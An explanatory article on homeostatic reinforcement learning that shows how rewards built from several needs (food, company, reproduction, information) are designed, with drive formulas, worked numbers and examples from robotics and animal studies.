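# Rewards built from several needs, and how homeostasis changes what an artificial agent pursues

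## What does it mean to reward an agent for several needs?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent may control a robot, a video game character or a simulated animal. Often the reward measures one thing, such as points scored, and more is always better. In a smaller line of research, the agent has several needs, each with a target level, and its reward depends on how far it is from those targets. Eating then brings a large reward when the agent is short of food, and no reward or a negative one when it has had enough. This is called homeostatic reinforcement learning, after homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar near steady values.

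### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step of learning, the agent is in some state. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the agent is and what it can reach. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that can be negative. The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time.

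A reward now and a reward much later may not count the same, so an agent that maximises reward over time needs a rule for weighting them. The usual rule uses a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The agent tries to maximise the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

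The value function is the agent's estimate of that sum, starting from a given state and following its policy. A state's value can differ greatly from its reward. A corridor that leads to a kitchen gives no reward itself, but an agent that has eaten in the kitchen a few times will give the corridor a high value. In a common method, the agent updates its estimates after each step. It adds the reward it received to the discounted estimate for the state it has reached, then moves its estimate for the state it left part of the way towards that total. Over many visits, these updates raise the estimates for states further back along the route to the meal.

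### An agent with two needs

One example of an agent with several needs is a simulated animal that needs food and company. A need is a quantity that the designer builds the agent to keep supplied, and its current value is the need level. The food level falls a little at every step and rises when the agent eats. The company level falls while the agent is alone and rises when another agent is near. These two levels make up the agent's internal state. The designer also picks a setpoint, or target value, for each need, which is 10 for both in this example. An agent at food 4 and company 9 is hungry but has nearly all the company it needs.

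The drive is one number that measures how far all the need levels are from their setpoints, and the reward for an outcome is usually the drive before it minus the drive after it. Suppose the setpoint for food is 10. A meal that adds three units to a food level of 4 brings it to 7, which lowers the drive and earns the agent a positive reward. The same meal at 10 brings the level to 13. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that eating at or beyond the setpoint raises the drive and so earns a negative reward. An agent that has reached food 10 does better to stop eating and look for company, if its company level is low.

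Suppose a different agent in the same world always gets one point per meal, so its five-hundredth meal is worth as much as its first. Discounting does not change this. With γ = 0.9, a meal at every step adds up to a finite total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, but each meal is still worth a full point when the agent eats it. Company matters to this agent only if it leads to food.

The agent with two needs stops eating when it has enough, but returns to the kitchen when its food level falls again. It may also eat past the setpoint of 10 if it has learned to recognise the signs of a coming shortage, because the discounted sum includes later deviations as well as the present one.

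An agent rewarded for meeting several needs must be able to sense the level of each one, an ability called interoception. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) splits what its agents observe into information about the outside world and information about their own internal condition. A plate of food looks the same to a starving agent and a full one, but they should act differently. For that reason, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker note in their survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) that the need levels have to be part of the state from which the agent learns. In a simulation, the designer can give the agent the exact numbers, but a robot has to read them from gauges, which can be wrong. People can also be unsure whether they are hungry or only tired.

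An outcome's effective reward is what it is worth to the agent at its current need levels. A meal may have a positive effective reward in the morning and a negative one after lunch, even though the designer's formula hasn't changed. So we can describe the agent as having a reward that changes from hour to hour, or as having a fixed reward that depends on a state that includes its own body. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield consider the second description for animals, with hunger as one more fact about the environment. They find it harder to defend once moods and moral attitudes also affect value, as when a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam or to a committed vegetarian. Either description works for an artificial agent whose needs are two numbers in memory. The first is more useful to someone who can see the meals but not the need levels, because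 to them the agent's preferences appear to change.

### Reward, value and apparent goal

What an agent "is after" can refer to the reward function the designer wrote, the values the agent has learned from that function, or a goal an observer attributes to the agent based on its behaviour, and these can differ.

Suppose a designer rewards an agent for both food and company, and during training its only companion always stands beside the food. The agent learns to place a high value on that spot. An observer who sees it follow the companion will probably conclude that it is sociable, when it may just be hungry. Feeding the agent first and seeing whether it still follows would help show which. If someone moves the food, the reward function stays the same, but a hungry agent will keep going to the old spot until experience corrects its learned values.

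Setpoints can cause a similar confusion, because an artificial agent's setpoint is a number that can be read in its code, while an animal's may be only an inference. Bechtel and Bich (2024) report in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* that physiologists have long disagreed on this point. Some use the word as a metaphor, meaning that the animal defends a certain body temperature as if it had a thermostat. Others want to drop the word, because the brain region that was supposed to compare actual with target temperature does not seem to do so, and several independent mechanisms may together produce the balance. A system's return to a certain level is therefore weak evidence that the level is stored inside it.

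### Regulated needs, diminishing returns and unbounded objectives

"Having had enough" can mean that a need is regulated, so that too much is bad as well as too little, or that returns diminish, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before but still worth something. Under the simplest unbounded objectives, such as the point per meal, every unit is worth the same. The table shows what one more unit is worth in each case. For the regulated need it uses the plain gap between level and setpoint, which Moerland and colleagues describe as the most common choice, and for diminishing returns it uses the natural logarithm of the amount held.

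| Objective | From 4 to 5 units | From 10 to 11 | From 20 to 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated need, setpoint 10 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Diminishing returns | +0.22 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Unbounded, one point per unit | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The middle row never turns negative, so an agent of that kind stops only when the effort of getting the next unit exceeds the reward. If each unit takes 0.1 in effort, the agent stops at 10 units, just as the regulated agent does. If the effort falls to 0.01, it continues to 100, while the regulated agent still stops at 10. Much of the hope that bounded agents would be safer depends on this difference, which shows only when resources become easy to get.

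Ordinary experiments can hide whether an animal's reward depends on how much it drinks or on how much its thirst falls. Juechems and Summerfield give the example of a thirsty monkey that works for sips of liquid. While the monkey is well short of its setpoint, the reduction in its drive tracks the volume it drinks, so a model based on volume and a model based on thirst fit equally well. Their predictions differ near satiety, but researchers usually end the session before then and so don't record the choices that would tell the models apart.

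It is also not always obvious which kind of objective a real quantity, such as money, belongs to. Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that taxi drivers on shifts of variable length tend to work until they have earned a fixed sum and then go home, even on busy days when another hour would pay unusually well. That looks like a setpoint for daily earnings. The drivers may still have no setpoint for lifetime wealth, since people who have grown rich often go on wanting more.

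### Where the idea comes from

According to the medical reference work StatPearls, the physiologist Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1926 to describe the internal environment of the body that Claude Bernard had written about in 1865. Bechtel and Bich argue that the textbook picture, in which a mechanism corrects any departure from a fixed target, or setpoint, owes more to the cyberneticists of the 1940s, who studied control in both machines and animals, than to Cannon, whose notion was broader. Living bodies also change their targets, regulating temperature around a higher value than usual during fever and a lower one during hibernation. The example agent's fixed setpoint of 10 is an engineering simplification of the biology.

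Psychologists reached a similar idea by studying motivation. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce their drives. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes drive in such theories as a measure of the distance between internal state and setpoint. Hull also made drive reduction a central cause of learning, which is close to treating it as reward. His theory lost support when experimenters found that animals keep eating after food has been put directly into their stomachs, and that hungry animals will drink saccharin water, which does not feed them. Juechems and Summerfield note that these findings have other explanations, but concede that some behaviour follows liking alone. Drive reduction probably fails as a complete account of why animals act, but a designer can still use it to build an agent, because the designer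 decides what the agent's reward is.

In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables within physiological limits. This definition covers both the action of glands and learned behaviour. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between roughly 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and appetite, adrenaline and insulin all help to keep it there. Ashby's example of learning was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat sits where its skin gets neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire burns up or dies down.

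Ashby also built a machine on this principle, the homeostat. It had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the current sent to the other units. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch changed that unit's connections to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switching continued until the magnets settled. In one demonstration with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the machine went through three settings that failed before stopping at a fourth that kept the magnet stable. The homeostat regulated itself by blind search, with no reward signal and no estimate of which settings were likely to work.

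Reinforcement learning supplies such estimates, but it doesn't explain where the reward comes from. Its methods explain how an agent learns to collect a reward that whoever sets up the problem has already defined. This works for a video game, which has a score, but an animal in nature has no score to use. Juechems and Summerfield call this difficulty the "reward paradox". Yoshida and colleagues describe the opposite weakness in theories of homeostatic control, which explained how an organism should act to stay stable but mostly did not explain how it could learn what to consume or where to find it.

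Several researchers tried to combine internal drives with reinforcement learning. Moerland and colleagues point to Cañamero's 1997 work as an early implementation of such drives, though it did not use reinforcement learning. Konidaris and Barto added drives to reinforcement learning in 2006. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), by Laurencon and colleagues, describes their reward as built from drives that run from 0 to 1, with weights that change over time to mark which drive has priority. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin derived the reward directly from changes in the internal state, and most later work starts from their version.

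This gives an animal's reward a source inside its body, but the designer of an artificial agent still has to choose the setpoints and how heavily each departure from them counts, instead of how many points a meal is worth. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* argues that these parameters are not arbitrary, because the agent's viability depends on them. That is fair for stored energy, since an agent that runs out stops working. It is much less clear for company, where nothing breaks down at a level of 3 unless the designer has made it so.

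## How can food, social contact, reproduction and information each be made into a reward?

Biology is a good guide to what a food reward should measure, what raises and lowers that quantity, and where to set the target. The answers are less certain for social contact, and it is unclear whether reproduction and information have any level to measure.

### Food

In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues gave a simulated agent a body with three quantities to regulate. Nutrition stands for things such as blood glucose, stamina for the energy the agent recovers by resting, and restlessness for an agitation that builds up over time. Each has a setpoint. Nutrition and stamina also have a viable range, and the agent stops working if either leaves it.

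Between meals, an agent's nutrition level falls from h₀ to h₀e^(−t/τ) after time t, so about 37 per cent of it is left after a time τ without food. Each meal immediately adds a fixed amount α. If the agent eats every T steps, its level settles around an average of ατ/T. With meals of 5 units, a τ of 100 steps and a setpoint of 10, the agent has to eat about once every 50 steps to keep its average at the setpoint. If the designer halves τ but leaves the setpoint the same, the agent has to eat about every 25 steps and spends much more of its life looking for food.

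Cos and colleagues made a reward's value depend on these levels and tested the agent in environments with different supplies of resources. The form of that dependence strongly affected how stable the agent's body stayed and how well its cycles of behaviour suited its environment.

Food is the clearest case of a setpoint, because an animal can starve but can also be harmed by eating too much. Food may be several needs, since an animal with plenty of sugar can still be short of salt, and a designer can give each nutrient its own setpoint. A robot's nearest equivalent is battery charge, which falls as the motors and computer run and rises at the charger. A flat battery stops the robot, but a charger normally cuts out when the battery is full, so the setpoint is a full charge and the robot never has too much.

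### Social contact

An agent might value company only because it leads to food, like the agent in the earlier example whose companion always stood beside its meals. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* recounts Harry Harlow's experiments on rhesus monkeys, in which infants without their mothers preferred a soft mother-like figure to a wire one that supplied milk. The infants apparently valued contact for reasons other than feeding, although softness is only one part of company. The experiments did them lasting and largely irreversible harm.

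In 2019 the neuroscientists Matthews and Tye proposed that animals regulate social contact much as they regulate food, an idea known as social homeostasis. *Individual differences in social homeostasis* summarises their model as a detector that senses contact, a control centre that compares it with a setpoint, and an effector that drives a response to close the gap. In *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* (2026), Cressy, Jia and colleagues, including Tye, define the measured quantity as the amount of contact multiplied by its quality, which makes social contact harder to measure than blood sugar. The simulated animal with two needs avoids this problem by registering only whether another agent is near.

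The best evidence for a social need comes from keeping animals alone for different lengths of time. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice of six strains from their cagemates, then watched them for ten minutes after a reunion. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent in contact, but isolation beyond five days had no added effect. One hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. Some strains responded much more strongly than others. In the most responsive strain, isolated mice didn't investigate objects any more than usual, so they were not simply more active.

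Liu and colleagues also found one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that was active during isolation and another that was active at reunion, much as the brain has separate cells for hunger and fullness. When they used light to switch on the isolation neurons in mice that were already with others, the mice sought more contact. The mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, which suggests that the signal is unpleasant. Mice needed touch to register that others were present, so rewarding a simulated mouse merely for seeing its companions would not reproduce this need.

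This evidence supports a social need that grows with deprivation and fades with contact, but it doesn't show whether company has a setpoint or only diminishing returns. To find out, researchers would have to test whether mice work to get away from too much company. Cressy and colleagues' model covers such a surplus, as in overcrowding, but isolation experiments test only the shortage.

People respond to short isolation in a similar way, though less strongly than to hunger. In *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, participants reported more loneliness and a greater desire for contact the longer they were alone. Going without food had almost twice as large an effect on their hunger and desire for food. Isolation did not increase the desire for food, and going without food did not increase the desire for contact. Mice may keep the two needs less separate.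 In *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*, a short period alone made them eat more as well as seek more company. An artificial agent with an independent variable for each need would probably keep its needs more separate than a mouse does.

The social setpoint also seems to move. In the social homeostasis model, it shifts when an animal fails to reach it for long enough. Animals that have been alone for a long time tend to avoid company instead of seeking it. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* describes an experiment in which brief isolation produced midbrain activity in people much like the response to fasting, but the response was weaker in those who scored high on chronic loneliness. If a designer copied this shift, an agent that could never find company would eventually stop looking, which might be useful or might defeat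 the purpose of the need.

Cressy and colleagues add a tolerated range around the setpoint, within which the animal makes no correction. They propose that experience changes its width, with moderate stress widening it and very high stress narrowing it. An artificial agent can have such a range too. If its setpoint for social contact were 10 and its tolerated range 8 to 12, a level of 9 would count as no deviation, and the agent could pursue something else.

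Breazeal (1998), in *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*, had already given a social need with a range of this kind to Kismet, an expressive mechanical head that she built at MIT. Kismet's social level drifts towards an end labelled "lonely" when nobody is there, and moves back during face-to-face contact. A person who moves too much or comes too close pushes the level past the comfortable range, towards the opposite end, labelled "asocial". Breazeal calls each such level a drive, a narrower use of the word than when it means a single number covering every need.

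Kismet can't meet its need for company alone, so it depends on people to respond to its facial expressions. Too little stimulation eventually makes it look sorrowful, which prompts the person to come closer, and too much makes it show distress, which prompts them to back off. In the first experiments, a human supplied the contact by moving sliders on a screen. The version in Breazeal's *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (2003) sees people through four cameras and has three needs: to engage with people, to engage with toys and to rest.

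Kismet does not learn from any of these levels as a reward. A level outside its range strengthens the behaviours that would correct it, through connections that Breazeal designed by hand. A designer could instead reward the robot each time its social level moves back towards the range. But all of Kismet's levels return to normal when it sleeps, so a robot that learned from this reward could satisfy its need for company by going to sleep.

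Social reward also involves more than contact. The essay *Reward Function Design* argues that people find approval and sympathy rewarding, and that imagining a friend's admiration, or believing that a distant friend is happy, can be enough. A sensor for nearness or touch would not detect these rewards. A designer would have to compute them from what the agent believes about other people, which is much harder than timing how long it spends with them.

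### Reproduction

An animal can live a full life without mating, so nothing in its body runs out as energy does. Its urge to mate may still come and go. A designer could imitate this urge with a level that falls with time since the last mating, but the level wouldn't represent any bodily store. The alternative is to treat reproduction as the standard by which evolution selects an animal's other rewards, rather than as a need.

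Kenji Doya, Eiji Uchibe and Stefan Elfwing explored this question with the Cyber Rodents, small wheeled robots that Doya says can capture battery packs and exchange "genes" by infrared. The genes are numbers that set how a robot learns and how it chooses between activities. In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (2014), Elfwing and Doya simulated a colony of 80 such robots, because running hundreds of generations with real ones would have been impractical.

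Four robots at a time shared an arena 2.5 metres square with 4 to 16 energy sources. Each robot lived for 288 seconds. Two robots that met face to face could mate by exchanging genes, and each one's chance of producing offspring rose in proportion to its own energy. A robot therefore had to divide its time between finding energy and finding partners.

Selection among Elfwing and Doya's robots came from their meetings with each other, with no outside overseer to score them or pick the parents. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* explains this method. Each robot learned from scratch, by reinforcement learning, how to forage, wait for a partner and mate. Its genes supplied additional rewards that sped up this learning, and five weights that determined when it looked for energy and when it looked for a partner. Genes whose rewards helped a robot eat and mate efficiently spread through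 the colony.

After 1,000 generations, almost every robot went for energy if it saw only energy, and tried to mate if it saw only another robot's face. When they saw both an energy source and another robot's back, "foragers" always went for the energy, while "trackers" with energy above a threshold followed the other robot and waited for it to turn round. Of 70 populations, 33 were mainly foragers, 28 were mainly trackers, and 9 were mixed.

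The fittest population was a mixed one in four of the seven environments. When Elfwing and Doya varied the proportions in one of them, they found a stable balance at about 25 per cent foragers. Foragers do best when they are rare, because trackers do the waiting for them. As the share of trackers rose from nothing to 87.5 per cent, the average forager's lifetime matings rose from 10 to almost 13. Selection by reproduction produced two lasting sets of priorities in robots with identical bodies, so it does not always settle on one best balance between needs.

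Energy in this colony has no setpoint below the maximum, because more energy always improves the chance of offspring. Mating has no need level either. A robot's choice depended on its energy and its distance from what it could see, not on how long it had gone without a partner. The experiment therefore fits the view of reproduction as a standard better than the view of it as a regulated need. Doya's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) is now exploring which rewards evolve when survival, death and reproduction all depend on internal energy, according to OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group*.

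Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the distinction between reward and standard exact. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole life, while a reward function r gives it something to learn from along the way. For a particular learning agent and a range of environments, the optimal reward function is

r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h),

where h is the history of a life in which the agent learns from r. The average runs over the environments and over the different lives that the agent might have in each.

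The best r need not be F itself. Even in simple problems, Singh and colleagues found many reward functions that outperformed the obvious one. For example, an animal rewarded only when its offspring were born would probably starve before it learned anything, whereas a reward for eating lets it learn every day. A reward for exploring may also help if food moves around. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg extended the framework to intrinsic motivation, in which an agent explores or plays without any external reward.

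For an artificial agent, the designer takes evolution's place, so F is whatever the designer wants the agent to achieve. Food, company and information are worth rewarding only as far as they help achieve it. The framework doesn't require a reward for reproduction, and a designer has little reason to add one unless the study is about mating. The framework also doesn't make the best reward easy to find; the Cyber Rodents' rewards, for example, took 1,000 generations of trial and error.

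### Information

The simplest way to reward information is to reward novelty. One common rule gives a reward of 1/√n on the nth visit to a place, so the tenth visit brings about a third of the reward of the first. In a small world, this reward fades as everything becomes familiar. In a large or constantly changing world, the agent can always find something new, whether or not it learns anything from it.

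Another approach rewards prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe next and gets more reward the further wrong it is, which draws it towards things it does not yet understand. The weakness of this approach is that random noise stays unpredictable however much the agent learns. Suppose a screen shows the result of a new coin flip every second, and the reward is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what happened. The agent can never predict the flips better than 50 per cent of the time, so it keeps getting 1 bit per flip. In a corridor that it correctly predicts with 99 per cent confidence, it gets only about 0.01 bits per step. The agent therefore stays in front of the screen, a failure that researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

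Learning progress avoids this by rewarding the fall in error instead of the error. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, gives a version based on the work of Jürgen Schmidhuber, which in simplified form is

r = L(old model) − L(new model).

Here L is the total prediction error over a stretch of observations, and the two models are the agent's predictions before and after one update. The coin flips now earn nothing on average, because both models have an error of 1 bit per flip. If the agent learns a pattern and its confidence in the right answer rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the error falls from 1 bit to 0.15, which earns a reward of 0.85 per observation. A further rise to 99 per cent earns only 0.14, and almost nothing is left to gain after that.

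Csaky tests both models on observations that come after the update, so an agent can't earn a reward by memorising old noise. This delays the reward, because the agent has to wait for those observations to find out how much its learning was worth. He offers the formula as part of a research agenda, not as a proven design.

With this reward, the agent loses interest in any one pattern but moves on to the next one it can learn, so its curiosity as a whole doesn't satiate. Csaky expects it to also improve its own senses, memory or computing power when these limit its learning. He subtracts penalties for observation, energy, computation and memory from the reward, which can give the agent a reason to stop. But this limit depends on diminishing returns, and it loosens as computation gets cheaper. An agent with modest setpoints for food and company could still have an open-ended appetite for resources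 if its designer added curiosity in this form.

An information reward can also trap an agent without any noise. Empowerment, one such reward, measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a grid whose central cell allows four moves, each leading somewhere different. That cell has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A toy with 16 buttons that each light a different lamp has 4 bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment could do better by pressing the buttons than by exploring the rest of the grid. Belikov notes that, in general, such an agent may stay in a small area if it can reach many different states there.

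He proposes an experiment in which energy is limited, so that an agent stuck in a habit such as watching coin flips would run out. This is not yet a result, but it is a good reason to combine information with other needs. While the agent watched, its food level would keep falling until a meal was more rewarding than another flip. It might still return to the coin flips after every meal.

A designer can also regulate information directly. Kismet has a stimulation level that drifts towards "bored" when little happens or an interaction becomes too predictable, and towards "confused" when the robot receives more than it can take in. Breazeal's 1998 design also included a level for how often the robot's expectations were met. If they were always met, the robot would favour situations that broke some of them, so the target was a moderate amount of surprise. Her early experiments left out the parts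 of the design that concerned learning, but in principle such a robot would leave a screen that surprised it too often and would have no reason to leave one that surprised it at the target rate.

Information could instead be a need that returns each day. The level would measure recent learning progress and drain over time, as nutrition does. With a setpoint of 10 bits and a τ of 24 hours, the agent would have to learn about 10 bits a day to stay at the setpoint, and would have no reason to learn much more. Part of Kismet's first design was similar. Its fatigue rose with the time it spent awake and the number of things it learned, and past a threshold it was to sleep and consolidate what it had learned before starting again.

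A daily need for information would stop curiosity from taking up all the agent's time, but it is less natural than a daily need for food. Knowledge does not vanish overnight, so the designer has to invent both the daily drain and the amount the agent needs. In a small world that the agent already understood, its information level would stay low permanently, giving it a constant incentive to leave. The limit could also discourage learning when the agent needs it, such as when something new and dangerous appears late in the day.

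The table compares the four needs.

| Need | What the agent measures | What lowers the level | What raises it | Natural setpoint | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Energy and nutrients, or battery charge | Time and activity | Eating or charging | Yes, though for a battery it is usually just "full" | The simulated agent of Cos and colleagues |
| Social contact | Amount and quality of recent contact | Time alone | Company, which for mice has to include touch | Probably, but it varies between individuals and can move | Kismet's social level |
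| Reproduction | At most, time since the last mating | Time, if the designer chooses | Mating | No; it works better as a standard for selecting other rewards | Cyber Rodents |
| Information | Novelty, prediction error or learning progress | Familiar or fully learned surroundings | New places, surprises or learnable patterns, depending on the measure | No, unless the designer sets one | Kismet's stimulation level |

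## How does a deficit turn into a reward?

After choosing a level and a setpoint for each need, a designer still has to turn the gaps between them into a reward. The usual rule is to reward any fall in the drive, and it comes from Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011). Their *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) developed the theory further and used it to simulate several patterns of animal behaviour.

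### The drive formula

If h*ᵢ is the setpoint of need i and hᵢ is its present level, the drive is

D(H) = (Σᵢ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

Here H stands for the whole internal state, and the sum runs over all the needs. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a surplus of 3 counts as much as a shortage of 3. The exponent n controls how much large gaps count compared with small ones, and the root m compresses the total. An outcome that changes the internal state from H to H + K earns

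r = D(H) − D(H + K).

The simulated animal, for example, needs food and company, each with a setpoint of 10. When food is at 4 and company is at 8, the gaps are 6 and 2. With n = 4, each gap is raised to the fourth power, giving 1,296 and 16, which add up to 1,312. With m = 2, the drive is the square root of that sum, or 36.2. A meal of 3 units cuts the food gap to 3 and the drive to √97, or 9.8, so the agent's reward is the difference, 26.4. The table shows the reward for the same meal in other states.

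| Food gap before the meal | Company gap | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 short | 2 short | 36.2 | 9.8 | +26.4 |
| 3 short | 2 short | 9.8 | 4.0 | +5.8 |
| None | 2 short | 4.0 | 9.8 | −5.8 |
| 3 short | 6 short | 37.1 | 36.0 | +1.1 |

An agent that is 3 units short of food gets only about a fifth as much reward from a meal when it is very lonely as when it is slightly lonely, even though the meal reduces its food deficit by the same amount in both cases.

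Keramati and Gutkin apply the theory only to rewards with a regulatory system behind them, and leave social rewards and novelty as a challenge for later work. So a designer who gives an agent a need for company goes further than they did. Yoshida and colleagues think this extension is reasonable, partly because of the neurons Liu and colleagues found in isolated mice.

### Four patterns from one formula

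Keramati and Gutkin argue that this formula reproduces four patterns in animal behaviour. To derive them, let x be the agent's shortage of food, and let R be the amount that its other needs add to the sum inside the brackets. The drive is then D(x) = (xⁿ + R)^(1/m), and a meal of k units, small enough not to overshoot the setpoint, earns

r = D(x) − D(x − k).

The drive rises with x for any positive n and m, so a larger meal lowers it further and earns more reward. This agrees with experiments in which rats have to press a lever more times for each successive reward and keep going longer when the rewards are bigger.

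Hungrier rats keep going for longer too. In the formula, a small increase in x changes the reward for a given meal at the rate D′(x) − D′(x − k), where D′ is the slope of the drive. A hungrier agent therefore gets more from the meal only if the drive becomes steeper as the shortage grows. Differentiating the drive twice shows that it does so when

(n − 1)R + (n/m − 1)xⁿ > 0.

If n > m > 1, neither term can be negative, and at least one is positive whenever the agent has any gap.

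The same steepening makes the agent avoid risk. Suppose an agent with gaps of 6 and 2 can choose between a certain meal of 3 units and a coin toss for 6 units or nothing. The certain meal earns a reward of 26.4. Six units would earn 32.2, so the coin toss earns 16.1 on average. Keramati and Gutkin simulated a similar choice between two compartments that each supplied, on average, just enough energy to cover what the agent used. The agent learned to prefer the compartment with the steadier supply, which kept it closer to its setpoint.

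Yoshida and colleagues add that such agents are averse to losses. With gaps of 3 and 2, gaining a unit of food gives a reward of 4.2, while losing one gives −6.6. This does not fully match how people treat losses, because people will often gamble to avoid a certain loss. The agent would rather lose one unit for certain than take an even chance of losing two or none, which gives −7.7 on average. Keramati and Gutkin list this difference between gains and losses among what their model does not yet explain.

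The remaining pattern is that a shortage of one thing reduces the value of another. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, for example, and a shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. When the agent's other needs get worse, R rises, and the reward for the meal changes at the rate

(1/m)[(xⁿ + R)^(1/m − 1) − ((x − k)ⁿ + R)^(1/m − 1)].

If m is greater than 1, the power 1/m − 1 is negative, so the bigger of the two bracketed sums gives the smaller result. The rate is then negative and the meal loses value. (The 2014 paper prints this inequality with the wrong sign, but its text describes the effect correctly and the 2011 paper has the right sign.)

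### Choosing the exponents

All four patterns hold in every state only if n > m > 1. The 2014 paper gives this condition, but the 2011 paper has m > n > 2, and the review by Yoshida and colleagues, which Gutkin co-wrote, has m > n > 1. The next table shows results for several choices of n and m with the same meal of 3 units.

| Exponents | 6 short of food, company at setpoint | 3 short of food, company at setpoint | 3 short of food, 6 short of company |
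|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4, m = 2 | 27 | 9 | 1.1 |
| n = 2, m = 1 (sum of squares) | 27 | 9 | 9 |
| n = 2, m = 2 (Euclidean distance) | 3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| n = 1, m = 1 (sum of the gaps) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| n = 2, m = 4 (reversed order) | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

In the bottom row, the hungrier agent gets less reward from the meal, the opposite of what the theory is meant to explain. So the version with n greater than m is correct, and the other two must be misprints.

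The 2014 paper also calls m = n = 1 the Euclidean case, but those values add the gaps together. For gaps of 6 and 2, they give a drive of 8, while the straight-line distance is 6.3. Euclidean distance requires m = n = 2, as the 2011 paper and the review state. Euclidean distance nearly meets the condition. Greater hunger makes a meal more valuable as long as some other need is also off its setpoint, but makes no difference when food is the only shortage.

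A plain sum of squares is simple, makes food more valuable to a hungry agent, and makes the agent avoid risk. But a meal's reward does not depend on how much the agent lacks company, because each need contributes a separate term, and the terms for other needs cancel when the drive after the meal is subtracted from the drive before it.

The agent can still set priorities. When it is 3 units short of food and 6 short of company, 3 units of company earn a reward of 27 and 3 units of food earn 9, so it looks for company. In a single choice between outcomes that are certain, m doesn't affect which is best, because taking a root never changes the order of the totals.

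The root matters when the agent weighs a reward against something outside the drive, such as effort. Suppose the effort of fetching the meal subtracts 5 points and no company is available. The sum-of-squares agent fetches the meal because its reward of 9 is more than 5. The agent with n = 4 and m = 2 would get a reward of only 1.1, so it doesn't fetch the meal until its food gap has grown to between 4 and 5. This kind of inhibition may be realistic for an animal, but a designer could reasonably decide that a lonely robot should still recharge on time.

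One reviewer of the 2014 paper by Keramati and Gutkin objected that n and m were arbitrary, which weakened the claim to have shown how an animal ought to behave. In the published version, Keramati and Gutkin suggest reading the drive as a measure of how improbable an internal state is for that species, with

p(H) proportional to e^(−D(H)).

With a single need, n = 4 and m = 2 make this a bell curve centred on the setpoint. Evolution would then determine both the exponents and the setpoints. An artificial agent has no evolutionary history, but its designer could choose a drive that rises with the agent's risk of breaking down at each level.

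### What each need is worth at the moment

For an outcome that is small compared with the gaps, a simpler calculation is enough. The reward is approximately

r ≈ w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …,

where kᵢ is the amount the outcome adds to need i, and the effective weight wᵢ is how steeply the drive falls as that need is met. If every need is below its setpoint and xᵢ is the gap for need i, then with n = 4 and m = 2 the weight is

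wᵢ = 2xᵢ³ / D.

When the gap is 6 for food and 2 for company, food has a weight of 11.9 and company has a weight of 0.44. After a 3-unit meal, the weights are 5.5 and 1.6. A second 3-unit meal brings food to its setpoint, which reduces its weight to zero and raises the weight of company to 4. The gap for company is still 2, but its weight is about nine times what it was before the meals. The weights change as soon as the levels do, although the agent's learned values may take longer to adjust.

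The approximation is accurate when the agent eats a little, but it overestimates the reward for eating a lot, because the drive becomes less steep as the agent eats. At a food gap of 6, eating 0.1 units gives a reward of 1.18, and the weight gives an estimate of 1.19. Eating 3 units gives a reward of 26.4, but the estimate is 35.8.

The ratio of the two weights is the ratio of the gaps raised to the power n − 1, whatever the value of m. If the gap is 6 for food and 2 for company, food counts 27 times as much as company when n = 4, but only 3 times as much when n = 2. A designer can therefore use n to set how strongly the agent concentrates on its largest shortage.

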